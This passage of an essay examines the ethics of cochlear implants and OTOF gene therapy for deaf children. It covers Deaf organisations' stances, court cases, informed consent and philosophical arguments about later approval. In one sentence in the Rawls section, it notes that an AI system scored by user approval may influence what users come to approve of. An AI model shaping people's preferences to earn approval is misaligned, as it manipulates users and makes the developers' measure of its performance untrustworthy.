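Lane's task force was largely right about the evidence in 1991. In a July 2001 telephone conference, the implant researcher Karen Kirk described the first results in children as very modest (transcript in CDC's *Early Hearing Detection and Intervention*, 2001). Most of those children were over five when they got the device. They could pick up the rhythm of speech and some vowels but understood very little through listening alone.

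Results have improved greatly since then, and the claim that there is no evidence of benefit no longer holds. The task force had also predicted that adults like these children would "overwhelmingly decline" an implant if they had the choice. Most implanted people whom researchers have interviewed are glad to have their implants, although those studies tend to miss people who stopped using theirs.

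The complaint about signing has lasted better. In its *Position Statement on Access to National Sign Languages as a Health Need* (2022), the WFD blames language deprivation on systems that prioritise implants and speech therapy "to the exclusion of" sign languages, rather than on the implant itself.

Deaf organisations sometimes overstate their case too. In a 2024 paper, the WFD claims there is growing evidence that implants work "markedly better" in children who also sign. Research so far has not established that signing either improves or harms speech. In *Implications of Language Deprivation*, the NAD says that perhaps 70% of deaf children are deprived of language, but its source is an article on a university news site. The share depends heavily on how much language a child must lack to count as deprived.

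### How Deaf organisations changed their positions

The NAD replaced its 1991 paper in 2000. In the new statement, which the CDC transcript includes, the association recognises parents' right to make informed choices and respects their decision to use implants. It no longer asks surgeons to refuse to operate, but it wants parents to meet successful deaf adults with and without implants, and it wants families to keep signing after surgery.

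In its 2000 statement, the NAD kept parts of its old position. It rejected the idea that doctors need to "fix" deaf people and said that parents still had a reasonable basis for declining an implant. It also stressed that an implant is a tool and not a cure, because an implanted child "is still deaf". This allowed the NAD to accept the device without giving up its view of deafness. If implanted children are still deaf, they can still belong to the Deaf community, and the association can welcome them as members.

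Some individual Deaf people and smaller groups remained opposed. In 2009 Audism Free America, a protest group, petitioned the FDA for an independent investigation into the long-term effects of implanting infants and children. ("Audism", a word Tom Humphries coined in the 1970s, means prejudice in favour of people who hear and speak.) According to Sorkin, the NAD's president joined one of the group's demonstrations in 2011 and said that all deaf children should grow up learning American Sign Language. That goes further on signing than the 2000 statement did, but it is compatible with allowing implants.

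The NAD now says that every deaf child has a right to a full language from birth, and it criticises medical professionals who tell parents they must choose between speech and signing. Its current list of *Position Statements* has headings for language deprivation and early hearing detection but none for cochlear implants, and its statement on language deprivation does not mention implants.

The WFD has moved in a similar direction. The 1991 NAD paper quotes an early WFD resolution that called implants encouraging for people who lost their hearing later, but said that "experimentation with young deaf children is definitely not encouraged". By 2024 the WFD was objecting that services offer families only implants and speech therapy. The Canadian Association of the Deaf leaves adults to decide for themselves, but still questions the success rates and ethics of implants in young children. It says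 an implant does not lessen a child's need for sign language.

These organisations do not represent everyone with hearing loss. IFHOH, an international federation of hard-of-hearing people, complains in its policy paper on implants that far too many people who could benefit from an implant do not have one. Its members mostly use spoken language, so they have more to gain from better hearing than Deaf signers do, and a decline in signing threatens them less.

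### Deaf parents who choose implants

Some Deaf parents choose implants for their children, as the parents of the five signing children in Davidson and colleagues' study did. The documentary *Sound and Fury* (2000) followed a Deaf couple, Peter and Nita Artinian, whose young daughter Heather asked for an implant. They looked into it and refused, partly because they feared she would drift away from the Deaf world. A few years later they changed their minds, and Heather and her mother both got implants.

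Several of the objections don't apply when Deaf parents choose an implant for their child. These parents know what a Deaf life is like, so a clinic can hardly have misled them about it. Their child will also sign from birth and grow up in the Deaf community, so the community doesn't lose a member. The risks of surgery and the problem of deciding for a baby remain. But if Deaf parents can see an implant as an addition to their child's life, it need not be a rejection of deafness. Hearing parents who choose an implant have to do much more to give their child the same access to Deaf life.

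### Gene therapy for OTOF deafness

A new treatment for a rare form of deafness has made the dispute more urgent. Children with this form are born deaf because both their copies of the OTOF gene are faulty. Their inner ears are otherwise intact, but their hair cells cannot make enough working otoferlin, a protein needed to pass signals to the auditory nerve. The condition affects about 50 newborns a year in the United States.

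On 23 April 2026 the FDA approved Otarmeni, a gene therapy for this kind of deafness. According to Regeneron's *Otarmeni™ (lunsotogene parvec-cwha) Approved by FDA as First and Only Gene Therapy* (2026), a surgeon infuses modified viruses into the cochlea, in an operation much like the one for an implant. The viruses carry a working copy of the gene into the hair cells, which can then make the protein.

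The main trial covered 20 children aged 10 months to 16 years, half of them treated in one ear and half in both. Before treatment, all had profound hearing loss, and their brainstems showed no electrical response to even the loudest test sounds.

| Result | Children |
|---|---|
| Could hear sounds of 70 decibels or quieter at 24 weeks | 16 of 20 |
| Brainstem responded to sounds of 90 decibels or quieter at 24 weeks | 14 of 20 |
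| Had normal hearing, including whispers, at 48 weeks | 5 of 12 |

The study had no untreated group, but that matters less than usual because children with this condition do not start hearing on their own. Its main target was modest, since a child who hears nothing quieter than 70 decibels typically no longer needs an implant but would still need hearing aids to follow ordinary conversation. The figure for normal hearing is more impressive, but it comes from only 12 children.

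Two months later Huxiu's *AAV基因疗法重复给药治疗OTOF相关耳聋的临床研究发表* (2026) reported on a separate Chinese gene therapy. Shu Yilai's team in Shanghai had already treated one ear in each of four children, and now treated the other. Doctors had worried that antibodies from the first dose would block the second. After 26 weeks, the quietest sounds that produced a brainstem response in the newly treated ears had fallen from over 95 decibels to 43, 53, 63 and 80. Three of the children also became clearly better at locating sounds.

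The FDA granted accelerated approval, which it may withdraw if the rest of the trial does not confirm the benefit. HHS's *FDA Approves First-Ever Gene Therapy Treatment for Genetic Hearing Loss* (2026) notes that the decision came 61 days after the application. Regeneron provides the drug free in the United States, but families may still have to pay for the operation. WVBO-FM's *Children’s Wisconsin first in nation to provide gene therapy for treating genetic* (2026) reports that the first American centre to offer the approved treatment had given it to two children by late August. A rival company, Sensorion, stopped work on its own OTOF therapy in June, according to Jensen's *Sensorion, citing Regeneron competition, shifts focus to a different hearing loss therapy* (2026).

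Deaf organisations have responded in different ways. Two weeks after the FDA approved the gene therapy, the NAD published *Standing Our Ground* (2026), in which it "firmly opposes" using gene therapy to alter hearing status. The NAD compares attempts to eliminate deafness with historical eugenics and asks for Deaf leaders to take part in every stage of the research. This is more critical than its 2000 position on implants. Unlike in 1991, the NAD does not ask the FDA to withdraw its approval or surgeons to refuse to provide the treatment, and it still calls informed choice essential.

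The day after the approval, Gallaudet University's think tank on gene editing took a more open position, saying that some Deaf people would welcome the therapy, others would feel grief or resistance, and all of these responses were legitimate. In 2024, after reports that a British toddler could hear following a trial, the British Deaf Association had already called for a detailed discussion before any widespread use. The National Deaf Children's Society's *Medical Advancements in Genetics and Interventions to Prevent or Reduce Hearing Loss* (2024) recognised families' right to use such treatments.

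The NAD could accept implants partly because an implanted person remains deaf. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Restoring Hearing, Redefining Identity* (2025) points out that this reasoning applies less to gene therapy, which works inside the body and could be permanent. A child who can hear at all times has much less practical need to sign, and can't take off a processor at twenty to find out whether they prefer silence. But they also avoid the decades of upkeep that many implanted adults complain about.

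Only about 50 children born each year in the United States are eligible for OTOF therapy, so it can hardly threaten Deaf culture by itself. A treatment for deafness caused by the GJB2 gene, the most common genetic cause in North America and Europe, would bring a bigger change. Gallaudet University reports that researchers treated the first child in a GJB2 trial in August 2026. It also notes that these therapies add a working gene to cells in the ear but do not change the DNA that a person passes on, so a treated child could still grow up to have deaf children. Talk of "editing out" deafness can obscure this.

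For some families, the new research makes the decision about an implant harder. Regeneron's approval excludes any ear that already has an implant, and future therapies may have similar limits. Parents of a baby with GJB2 deafness could choose an implant now and perhaps rule out a better treatment later, or wait for a therapy that may not arrive before the best years for learning to hear have passed. Signing would at least give the child a language in the meantime. It would also help if a gene therapy wore off, since doctors do not yet know whether the effect lasts a lifetime.

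## Who may decide for the child, and by what standard?

Parents normally decide whether a deaf baby gets an implant. Ethicists disagree about what the parents should aim for, and about when a doctor or a court may overrule them. These two questions need separate answers, because a parent who chooses badly may still have the right to choose.

Four standards come up most often, and one case helps compare them. A one-year-old girl is profoundly deaf in both ears, gets no useful sound from hearing aids and is otherwise healthy. Her doctors recommend an implant, and her parents refuse. Much depends on whether her parents are Deaf and sign with her all day or are hearing and know no sign language.

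### The child's best interests

Under the best-interests standard, parents should choose whatever is best for the child overall, after weighing the benefits, risks and alternatives. Bradfield (2021), in *Hearing Parents’ Voices*, borrows an example from the philosopher Christopher Freiman in which a parent does something wrong by picking the worse of two schools that differ only in how well they prepare children for college and work.

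If the girl's parents are hearing, this standard clearly favours an implant, ideally with signing as well. Without the implant, she can't easily learn the language that everyone around her speaks. If her parents are Deaf, she already has a language and a community, so she has less to gain. An implant would still make it easier for her to deal with hearing neighbours and employers, but whether that outweighs surgery and years of therapy depends on how much one values hearing.

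Ouellette (2011) explains in *Hearing the Deaf* that ethicists disagree about who should judge what is best for the child. Some leave it to the parents, who may draw on their religion or family values, but then the child's best interests can hardly ever be cited against the parents' decision. Others treat it as an objective matter that outsiders can assess, though this may leave hearing doctors rating a Deaf life they know little about.

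The standard is also very demanding. Parents often fall short of the best possible choice, and courts do not intervene when they pick the second-best school, so the standard is more useful as a guide for parents than for judges.

### The harm threshold

In 2004 the physician and ethicist Douglas Diekema proposed a different test, under which others may overrule parents only if their decision is harmful enough to justify stepping in, not merely because a better one exists. According to Bradfield, Diekema requires the harm to be significant, serious, imminent and preventable. Parents who refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for religious reasons clearly cross this threshold, and American courts have ordered such transfusions.

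If the girl's parents are Deaf and refuse the implant, she will probably never have easy access to spoken language, which an implant would have a good chance of giving her. But she will have a full language and a family she can talk to. Bradfield judges the harm in refusals like this too small to count as neglect. "Imminent" harm is also an awkward test here, because the damage from waiting is small each week but adds up over several years.

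If her parents are hearing and have no plans to sign, she is heading for language deprivation, which affects far more than speech. That is a much stronger reason to step in, but not necessarily to operate, because the parents could learn to sign and the authorities could send a fluent signer to the home. The same reasoning applies to parents who choose an implant, see it fail and still won't sign.

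American courts have sometimes intervened when a child's life was not in danger. Zimmerman (2009), in *Do You Hear the People Sing*, cites an Iowa court that ordered the removal of children's tonsils and adenoids in 1972, and a New York court that ordered surgery on a child's deformity despite the mother's objection to transfusions. But Ouellette cites a 1942 case in which a Washington State court let a mother refuse the amputation two physicians had recommended for her child's deformed arm.

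### An open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that other people can violate some of an adult's rights in advance, while the adult is still a child. A two-month-old can't walk down the pavement, for example, but cutting off the baby's legs would already violate the right to walk there. Feinberg called these "rights-in-trust", because others must save them for the child. Together they make up the child's right to an open future.

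Davis (1997), in *Genetic Dilemmas and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, applied the idea to deaf parents who ask genetic counsellors to help them have a deaf child. Davis sees a conflict between the parents' autonomy and the child's future autonomy. In a longer version of the argument, which Ouellette quotes, Davis says it makes no difference whether deafness is a disability or a culture, because either way the child will have few options outside a small group. Davis has not said that every deaf child must have an implant, but Ouellette thinks the argument would support such a rule if implants were risk-free and always worked.

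The bioethicist Julian Savulescu does apply the idea to implants, arguing in *Refusing Cochlear Implants* (2009) that an implant gives a child an extra option. A hearing adult can easily become deaf, and someone with an implant can have it turned off, but a deaf adult cannot easily become hearing.

One reader replied that hearing adults can't really become deaf either, because they can't relive their childhoods without hearing. This is a fair point about the one-year-old, because speech alone would deprive her of a signing childhood, just as signing alone would probably keep her from speaking easily. Bradfield emphasizes that an implant plus a sign language leaves her more options than either alone, though the implant still involves surgery and hours of therapy during childhood.

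Deaf parents can offer a child both an implant and sign language more easily than hearing parents, who have to learn to sign first. Savulescu assumes that an implanted child can also take part in a signing community, but that happens only if someone teaches her to sign. So if an open-future standard counts against Deaf parents who refuse an implant, it also counts, though less heavily, against hearing parents who choose one and never sign.

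A deaf child's options are also hard to count. If we count the people she could talk to or the jobs she could do, speech gives her far more than signing. If we count the communities where she could feel fully at home, speech alone and signing alone may each give her one. If growing up as a native signer is itself an option, most deaf children of hearing parents lose it very early, with or without an implant.

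Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), argues that Feinberg's account gives no sound way to decide which options to protect. A strong version of the right would protect, as far as feasible, every option that an adult may choose. It would require parents of hearing children to teach them to sign too, which would take time from other things. A weak version would protect only the capacities people need to make their own choices. A Deaf adult who signs fluently has those capacities, so this version would guarantee a deaf child a language but not hearing.

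Most philosophers who cite Feinberg prefer a moderate version of the child's right to an open future, which requires a reasonable range of important options. This is more plausible, but someone has to decide whether easy speech is among those options, and whether native signing is. Millum objects that we can only decide this by appealing to other moral considerations, and that those considerations, rather than the right itself, then determine the answer.

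Millum also doubts that the right follows from adult autonomy. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If a man agrees today to lend someone his pen, it doesn't matter that he would refuse tomorrow. A baby has not yet made any decision to respect. The example of the baby's legs is misleading too, because cutting them off would be an assault even on a child who would never walk.

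In *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) concludes that the justified claims people make in the name of this right rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. That seems correct for the one-year-old. Asking what a choice will rule out is useful, but parents still have to decide which losses matter most.

### The zone of parental discretion

The ethicist Lynn Gillam describes a "zone of parental discretion", which covers decisions that are good enough even if they are not the best. Determining whether a decision falls inside it means asking whether going along with the parents would harm the child, then comparing that harm with the harm of overruling them. A somewhat harmful decision can therefore still be the parents' to make.

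Bradfield applies this to parents who refuse an implant. Bradfield accepts that implants generally improve deaf children's well-being and widen their futures, but thinks forcing one on an unwilling family may do more harm than leaving the child without it. An implant needs years of tuning, therapy and practice at home. If the parents won't take part, the child may go through surgery and end up with neither good speech nor a sign language. Deaf parents might also feel estranged from a child whose implant was ordered by a court.

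This is persuasive if the girl's parents are Deaf, because the benefit of a forced implant would be uncertain and the implant could damage the relationships through which she learns her first language. Bradfield overstates one risk, though, by saying that an implant "cannot be removed" once in place. Surgeons can remove it, although the ear does not return to its earlier state.

The argument for letting the parents refuse the implant is weaker if they are hearing and will not sign, because the girl would then have no accessible language, which is unacceptable on any reasonable view. It is also uncomfortable that the argument gets stronger the more firmly the parents refuse to support her after surgery. Courts may have to accept the parents' refusal, since judges can't supervise speech practice at home, but that doesn't make it a good decision.

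### Compelling parents, or letting children sue

Savulescu thinks implants should be legally required. He compares refusing one to denying an amputee child an artificial limb because the child gets about well enough on crutches. He also argues that a couple who deafened their hearing child would be guilty of abuse, and that refusing an implant can have a similar outcome.

The outcomes are less alike than this suggests, because a child who keeps ordinary hearing needs no operation or therapy, while an implanted child needs both and still hears much less well. The reader who denied that hearing adults can really become deaf suggested that the charge of neglect would be more convincing if a treatment gave ordinary hearing at little medical risk. Gene therapy for OTOF deafness has begun to do something like this for a few children, so the argument for compelling treatment may become stronger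 for them than it has ever been for implants.

A mother whose child did very well with two implants also objected to making implants compulsory. She wrote that the law cannot mandate the work that makes an implant succeed, and compared the policy to issuing bicycles to everyone who is obese. She was more worried about the many parents who want an implant for their child and can't get one.

Zimmerman, then a law student, agrees that court-ordered surgery is unworkable. He proposes instead that people whose parents refused an implant should be able to sue them for negligence as adults. A court would estimate the plaintiff's lost income, and could excuse parents who could not afford the operation. Anyone content with their parents' choice would not sue.

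The proposal would leave the decision with parents in name, but the threat of a lawsuit would push them towards surgery. It is also one-sided, because it gives no similar claim to someone whose implant failed and whose parents never used sign language. Estimates of lost income would be close to guesswork because implant results vary so widely. Zimmerman acknowledges that some parents would have no money to pay and that suing could estrange families. The adult's decision to sue would also depend on their view of their childhood, which that childhood had helped form.

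### What courts have done

In 2002 a Michigan court considered whether to order implants for two deaf brothers, Kyron and Christian, aged two and three. Their Deaf mother, Lee Larson, was raising them in American Sign Language. Ouellette reports that the local signing programme had no room for the boys, so they attended a school that taught deaf children only through speech and listening. They could not communicate with the staff or the other children. School officials urged Larson to choose implants. She looked into them and declined, and the boys' father agreed with her.

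Larson then left the boys with a friend while she was out of town, and the friend apparently abused them. A court found Larson neglectful for leaving them there and, with her consent, placed them in foster care while she took parenting classes. The foster parents did not use sign language. The boys' court-appointed guardian asked the judge to order implants, arguing that the best time for surgery ended at about age four. The state prosecutor supported the guardian and called Larson's refusal medical neglect. The agency that oversaw foster care did not support the guardian, because its policy was to let parents decide about elective surgery.

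At the trial, the state's expert said that the language areas of the boys' brains would not develop fully without implants. The Michigan Deaf Association replied that the brain needs language but not necessarily speech, and that the boys were getting language at home. The association's argument was stronger on this point, but one of Larson's experts overstated the case against implants by calling their benefits minimal for most children born deaf. Whatever the benefits of implants, the authorities had put two signing children in a home where nobody signed. If they were worried about language, a signing foster family would have been a much quicker remedy than surgery.

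The judge had "no doubt" that implants would be in the boys' best interest but ruled for Larson. She said the law did not let courts override parents' medical decisions except in an emergency. She also noted that Larson would not take part in the care after surgery.

A German court reached a similar result in Goslar. According to The Limping Chicken's *Deaf News* (2017), a senior ear, nose and throat doctor reported the parents of a deaf two-year-old to the youth welfare office after they refused implants. The parents were also deaf and, according to fluter's *Wer nicht hören will*, considered the risks too great. The doctor reportedly argued that carers alone should not make decisions that affect a patient's life so seriously. Deutscher Gehörlosen-Bund's *Die Dokumentation zur Fachtagung „Cochlea Implantat“* (2020) reports that on 29 January 2019 the court declined to order surgery because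 the child's welfare was not in danger. The first hearing had been due in November 2017, so the child was at least three by the time of the ruling, and the delay had used up much of the time that early surgery is meant to save.

As of 2011, Ouellette knew of no court that had overridden a parent's refusal of an implant. However, judges have given implants some weight when deciding who should raise a child, so refusing one may contribute to a parent losing custody. Zimmerman cites a 1997 Indiana case in which a mother refused her children hearing devices and contact with hearing children, and the court gave primary custody to the father. In a 2010 Mississippi case, a mother's resistance to an implant counted in favour of leaving her child with foster parents who supported it.

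### What a child's own voice can add

Heather Artinian, the girl in *Sound and Fury*, asked her Deaf parents for an implant when she was a small child. The family visited an implant centre and a school that taught through speech, and met people who had implants. Her parents refused and moved the family to Maryland, where she attended a school for the Deaf. With Deaf friends around her, she came to feel she did not need an implant.

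When the family returned to New York, few people nearby could sign. Artinian also learned that her father's employer had denied him a promotion because he was deaf. She asked again for an implant, and her hearing grandparents pressed her parents to agree. She got her first one in September 2002, aged nine. After intensive speech therapy she moved to a mainstream school where she was the only deaf student. She later studied at Georgetown University and Harvard Law School and became a lawyer.

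Her success shows that Zimmerman is wrong to say implants bring no measurable benefit by age seven or eight, but one very able child with a full first language is weak evidence that waiting is safe for the average child. Her changes of mind are more instructive. She wanted an implant when she lived in one place, felt no need for it in another, and wanted it again when she moved back. Each wish was a sensible response to where she was living, so adults should take a child's wish seriously but also ask what prompted it.

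Very young children's wishes are even harder to interpret. The National Deaf Children's Society's *How do I… decide if my child should have cochlear implant surgery?* describes two girls of about three. Kaya took out her hearing aids and refused to put them back in, which her mother saw as a clear preference for signing. Holi did not want to wear her new implant processors, and her family persevered until she did. Each mother may have been right about her daughter, but each interpreted her child's behaviour according to what she already hoped for.

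Older children can give reasons. Daisy, the 12-year-old whose parents left the choice to her, thinks they made the right decision, but says staff at her hearing tests constantly ask whether she wants implants. She feels as if doctors are trying to fix her. Once a child has given a considered answer, asking again at every appointment is a form of pressure. The one-year-old can't say what she wants, but her parents can at least talk to people who were once in her position and made different choices.

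### Is the parents' consent informed?

All four standards work better if parents understand what they are choosing. *Factors Influencing Parental Decision-Making in Pediatric Cochlear Implantation* (Rosenbluth and Mayrovitz, 2026) reviewed 25 studies from several countries and found that many parents decide while anxious, guilty or short of time. At least eight of the studies documented high stress. Three or four reported that unresolved grief over the diagnosis made the decision harder. Ten found that parents worried about the child's identity, communication or place among other people.

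In at least six studies, clinicians gave parents differing accounts of who should have an implant, what results to expect or how much therapy would follow. One study found that most online brochures were harder to read than guidelines recommend. Parents with no previous experience of deafness tended to rely heavily on clinicians and felt less certain afterwards.

These figures are numbers of studies, not parents, so eight out of 25 does not mean that a third of parents were highly stressed. Rosenbluth and Mayrovitz also did not formally assess the studies for bias, and many of the studies were small. The review is good evidence that these problems occur in many places, but it can't show how common they are.

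Other studies suggest that parents' decisions depend heavily on whom they meet. In *Cochlear Implant Decisions in South Africa*, seven of nine parents named medical professionals as their main source of information. One said, "I trusted that they knew better than me". Dutch parents interviewed for *Navigating sign language learning* described conflicting or negative advice about signing, and specialist organisations told some of them that their child did not need it. Rosenbluth and Mayrovitz found that meeting Deaf role models had led some families to put sign language first or delay surgery.

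*An approach designed to fail deaf children and their parents* argues that doctors breach the legal duty of informed consent when they leave parents poorly informed about how deaf children learn language. Parents can rely on a doctor's advice and still give valid consent, since few can check the research themselves. But a doctor who advises on surgery without mentioning language deprivation omits one of the most serious risks the child faces, and one that parents can act on.

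Ouellette wants clinicians to tell parents about psychological and social risks too, and to involve Deaf people in the process. That is sensible, but Ouellette also claims that people who grow up with an implant and speech alone are likely to suffer psychological trauma until they discover signing. The studies of implanted teenagers and adults don't support a claim that strong. A doctor who repeated it to parents would misinform them, as would one who left out the psychological and social risks.

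Parents who refuse an implant need good information as much as parents who choose one. They should know that the chance of easy speech shrinks as the child grows, and that their child needs fluent signing now, even before they have made up their minds about surgery. A family that learns of the deafness soon after birth usually has several months before surgery would take place, enough time to meet deaf adults with and without implants and start learning to sign.

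## Can a person's later approval justify a choice that formed that person?

Parents can't ask a baby's permission for surgery, but they can try to predict what the child will later think of it. Parents often defend braces and piano lessons by saying "You'll be glad we did this", and they can say the same about an implant. They would often be right, since most implanted teenagers and adults researchers have asked are glad to have theirs. But many Deaf adults are just as glad they grew up without one. If later approval were enough to justify the parents' choice, it could justify opposite choices for the same baby.

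### Consent after the fact

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described a parent's intervention as a wager that the child will later see its wisdom. He called this "future-oriented consent" because it depends on what children "will come to welcome" rather than what they welcome now. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, credits Dworkin with first suggesting that consent might work this way and Rosemary Carter with developing the idea in 1977.

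*Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) applies the idea to cochlear implants. Howard prefers "endorsement" to "consent", partly because it is doubtful that anyone can consent to something that has already happened. Endorsing a decision means judging that it was justified, not just liking how it turned out. Suppose a father gambles his child's college savings on slot machines and quadruples them. The child may be happy to have the money and still think the father should never have made the bet.

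Future endorsement is an attractive guide for parents because they can ask how their own child is likely to see a decision without first settling what makes a life go well. Hearing parents who can't imagine a deaf childhood can base their prediction on what deaf adults tell them. A child may also endorse a decision that was reasonable but not the best possible, so the standard allows for parents' jobs and the other people they care for.

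Howard then considers a problem from the political philosopher John Rawls. A psychiatrist could use a treatment such as shock therapy to replace one of a patient's philosophical beliefs with another. Afterwards the patient would sincerely hold the new belief and approve of the treatment. Rawls thought this approval had no bearing on whether the psychiatrist may give the treatment.

The psychiatrist's defence is circular. The psychiatrist justifies the treatment by the patient's later approval, but the treatment itself will cause that approval, so her approval gives no reason for treating her. The same difficulty arises when developers score an AI system by its users' final approval and the system has influenced what those users approve of.

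But Howard thinks that Rawls dismissed later approval too quickly. All our values have causes, and parents and schools influence children's values all the time. Later approval should be judged by whether the person can now defend the values behind it. An implanted adult might say that they love talking with their grandparents, which is a good reason to approve of the implant, whatever caused that love. A Deaf adult without an implant might say the same about signing with friends.

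Unlike Rawls's patient, a baby also has no opinion for the treatment to override. That makes an implant less of an imposition, but it also removes a possible check on later approval. We can ask whether the patient's new belief would have horrified her before the treatment. We can't ask this about a child who gets an implant in infancy, because the child forms every opinion about it after the parents have chosen.

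### A preference that is reasonable later but not now

*"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) starts with a case in which expecting to approve of a choice later seems to justify it. Harman is deciding whether to spend the evening working on a philosophy paper or go to a movie. She realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works on the paper, and concludes that she should.

Harman then imagines the parents of a deaf baby called Stevie. Without an implant, Stevie will probably become a happy deaf adult whose deafness has helped shape his interests, friendships and character. His parents will love the person he has become and will not wish he were utterly different. They can therefore predict that they will be glad they declined the implant, so they should decline it, by the same reasoning that kept Harman at her desk. She thinks this argument is bad, though it has the same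 form as the first.

She looks for the mistake by spelling out the steps that both arguments seem to need. She uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened, all things considered, to what would have happened otherwise, rather than feeling happy.

1. If I make this choice, I will later be glad that I did. My gladness will be reasonable and will not rest on misleading evidence.
2. If I will later reasonably prefer something, and will be no worse informed or worse at judging value than I am now, I should prefer it already.
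3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. So I should make it.

Harman calls the second step Reflection for Desires. It resembles a principle about belief that some philosophers accept. If you know you will later have good grounds for believing something, and will be at least as well informed then as now, you should arguably believe it already, much as you would trust an expert.

Harman defends the first step against the possible objection that love has distorted the parents' judgement. She thinks Stevie's parents can reasonably prefer the son they have, even while accepting that an implant would have given him a better life, because loving someone often includes loving what they are like.

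She therefore rejects Reflection for Desires. A belief should be true, and the truth doesn't change, so a later, well-informed belief is a good guide to what to believe now. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change even when nobody learns anything new, because it depends partly on whom we love and what they have become. When Stevie is twenty, his parents can reasonably prefer to have declined surgery because they love him as a deaf man. That man doesn't exist yet when they are deciding for the baby, so they can't use their love for him as a reason to decline.

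Harman's other main example is a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. She can correctly predict that she would love the child and never wish the child away. Yet she should wait until she is older, and her future love gives her no reason to conceive now. If she waits, she will have a different child, whereas Stevie would be the same individual either way.

Harman still thinks her reasoning about the paper was good. The paper matters more to her than the movie, which explains both why she will be glad to have worked and why she should work. Gladness is usually evidence that a choice was right, but it stops being good evidence if it comes from attachment to a particular person, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. People who grew up with an implant, or without one, may well be unable to identify with the person they would have become,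 so their gladness is weak evidence about the choice.

### Does this depend on deafness being worse?

Harman believes that being deaf is worse than being able to hear, because deafness limits a person's possibilities and the distinctive experiences of Deaf life do not outweigh the loss. Many Deaf people reject this claim, as does anyone who regards deafness as a mere difference. Most of her conclusions about later approval do not depend on it.

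| Harman's conclusion | Does it need deafness to be worse than hearing? |
|---|---|
| Reflection for Desires is false | No. It is enough that Stevie's parents are not obliged to prefer declining the implant |
| Predicting that you will be glad of a choice does not even make it reasonable to prefer it now | No. The fourteen-year-old's case is enough |
| Deaf adults' gladness does not show that curing deaf babies is wrong | No |
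| Parents of a deaf baby should prefer a cure | Yes |
| It can be reasonable to prefer something that is worse in every way you should care about | Yes |

The last conclusion depends on the claim because the young mother's case can't establish that conclusion. Having a baby at fourteen was worse for her but not for the child, who would otherwise never have existed.

Some deaf adults are glad that nobody cured them, and they think everyone else should be glad too. Since their own case is not special, they conclude that nobody should want to cure deaf babies. Harman replies that we should value Deaf adults as the people they are, but that this reason for gladness does not apply to a baby whom deafness has not yet shaped. Parents can therefore be glad that a Deaf friend is the way they are and still choose an implant for their own child.

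This is a good reply, but it is not an argument for implants, because implanted adults are also attached to the lives they have, and their approval does not prove that their parents chose well either. Harman's 2009 example also makes surgery look better than it is, since she supposes an implant would let Stevie function normally among hearing people, which no surgeon can promise. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), she imagines a safe and complete cure instead, so her point about gladness does not depend on the limits of current devices.

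### The clown whose father broke his legs

Howard agrees that the argument about Stevie fails but disagrees about why, rejecting the claim that deafness is worse. Howard thinks that Stevie's mother may be making the right decision for a bad reason. Instead of asking whether his mother will be glad and whether declining the implant is best overall, Howard asks whether Stevie will be glad and whether declining it is a permissible way to treat him.

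Howard argues that predicting someone will be glad of a choice proves nothing by itself, even when the choice won't change anyone's character. If you could spend the evening working on a paper or seeing an old friend, and would be glad of either, predicting your gladness wouldn't help you decide. The movie example is convincing only because we assume that Harman would regret going out. Howard adds that if our attachment to the people we have become always made later approval worthless as evidence, parents could not use it to justify piano lessons or camping either, since these also influence what a child comes to value.

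Howard's main example is a supposedly true story told by the writer A. J. Liebling. An old clown from the Fratellini circus family explained on French television why there were so few good young clowns. He said that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. Howard imagines the father reasoning that his son will be glad, just as he is glad his own father did the same to him. That prediction may be accurate, but breaking the boy's legs is still plainly wrong.

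Howard looks at how the son's approval would form, because the father thinks walking comically is splendid and wouldn't be persuaded that it is bad. The philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences as preferences that people unconsciously form to fit the options they have left. Others define them more narrowly. Martha Nussbaum, for example, counts a preference as adaptive only if the person ends up preferring a worse option. Howard uses Elster's definition because it concerns only how a preference arises, so the father can't answer the objection by insisting that clowning is a wonderful life.

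The father plans to close off other lives so that his son will become a clown. The son may come to love clowning for its own sake, or he may talk himself into liking it because he can do little else. The father can't tell which will happen, so he can't use his son's future gladness to justify the injury.

### Is a Deaf adult's contentment adaptive?

A critic might say that deaf adults have talked themselves into contentment in the same way. Howard thinks Stevie's mother can reasonably reject the comparison. She can hold that a deaf person who signs can choose from as wide a range of worthwhile lives as someone with an implant, and that many of the obstacles deaf people face come from how others treat deafness. The clown's father can't make a similar argument, because he set out to limit his son.

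Howard also refers to Elizabeth Barnes, who argued in a 2009 article against treating disabled people's preferences as adaptive. According to Harman, Barnes was criticising the idea that a deaf person's preference for their own life is sour grapes, meaning that they have persuaded themselves that a worse option is better because they can't escape it. That charge calls for caution, because a hearing person who assumes deafness is a misfortune can use it to explain away every Deaf person who says otherwise, and then no testimony could correct the assumption. Anyone who calls a preference adaptive should have evidence about how it formed, beyond finding it surprising.

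But the test for adaptive preferences is less neutral than Howard hopes. To apply it, we have to decide whether going without an implant leaves a child with fewer options. That is much the same as the dispute the test was meant to avoid, over whether deafness is worse than hearing. Howard concedes that the account is simplified and claims only that the mother's view is reasonable. Someone who thinks, as Savulescu does, that an implant gives a child an extra option could reasonably be more suspicious of a deaf adult's approval.

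The same suspicion can apply to people with implants. A person who got an implant and never learned to sign has also missed something, and may have come to accept that without noticing.

### Comparing both futures

Howard proposes that a parent's decision is justified if the parent can reasonably predict both that the child will reasonably be glad of it and that the child would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Harman's example of spending the evening working on her paper passes this test, because she would be glad to have worked and would have regretted going out, but the implant and clown cases do not pass.

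| Decision | Child's likely view if the parent does this | Child's likely view if the parent does the opposite | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Stevie an implant | Reasonably glad | Reasonably glad | No verdict |
| Decline the implant | Reasonably glad | Reasonably glad | No verdict |
| Break the son's legs | Glad, but perhaps only because he has adapted | Reasonably glad | His approval can't justify breaking his legs, but it can justify leaving them alone |

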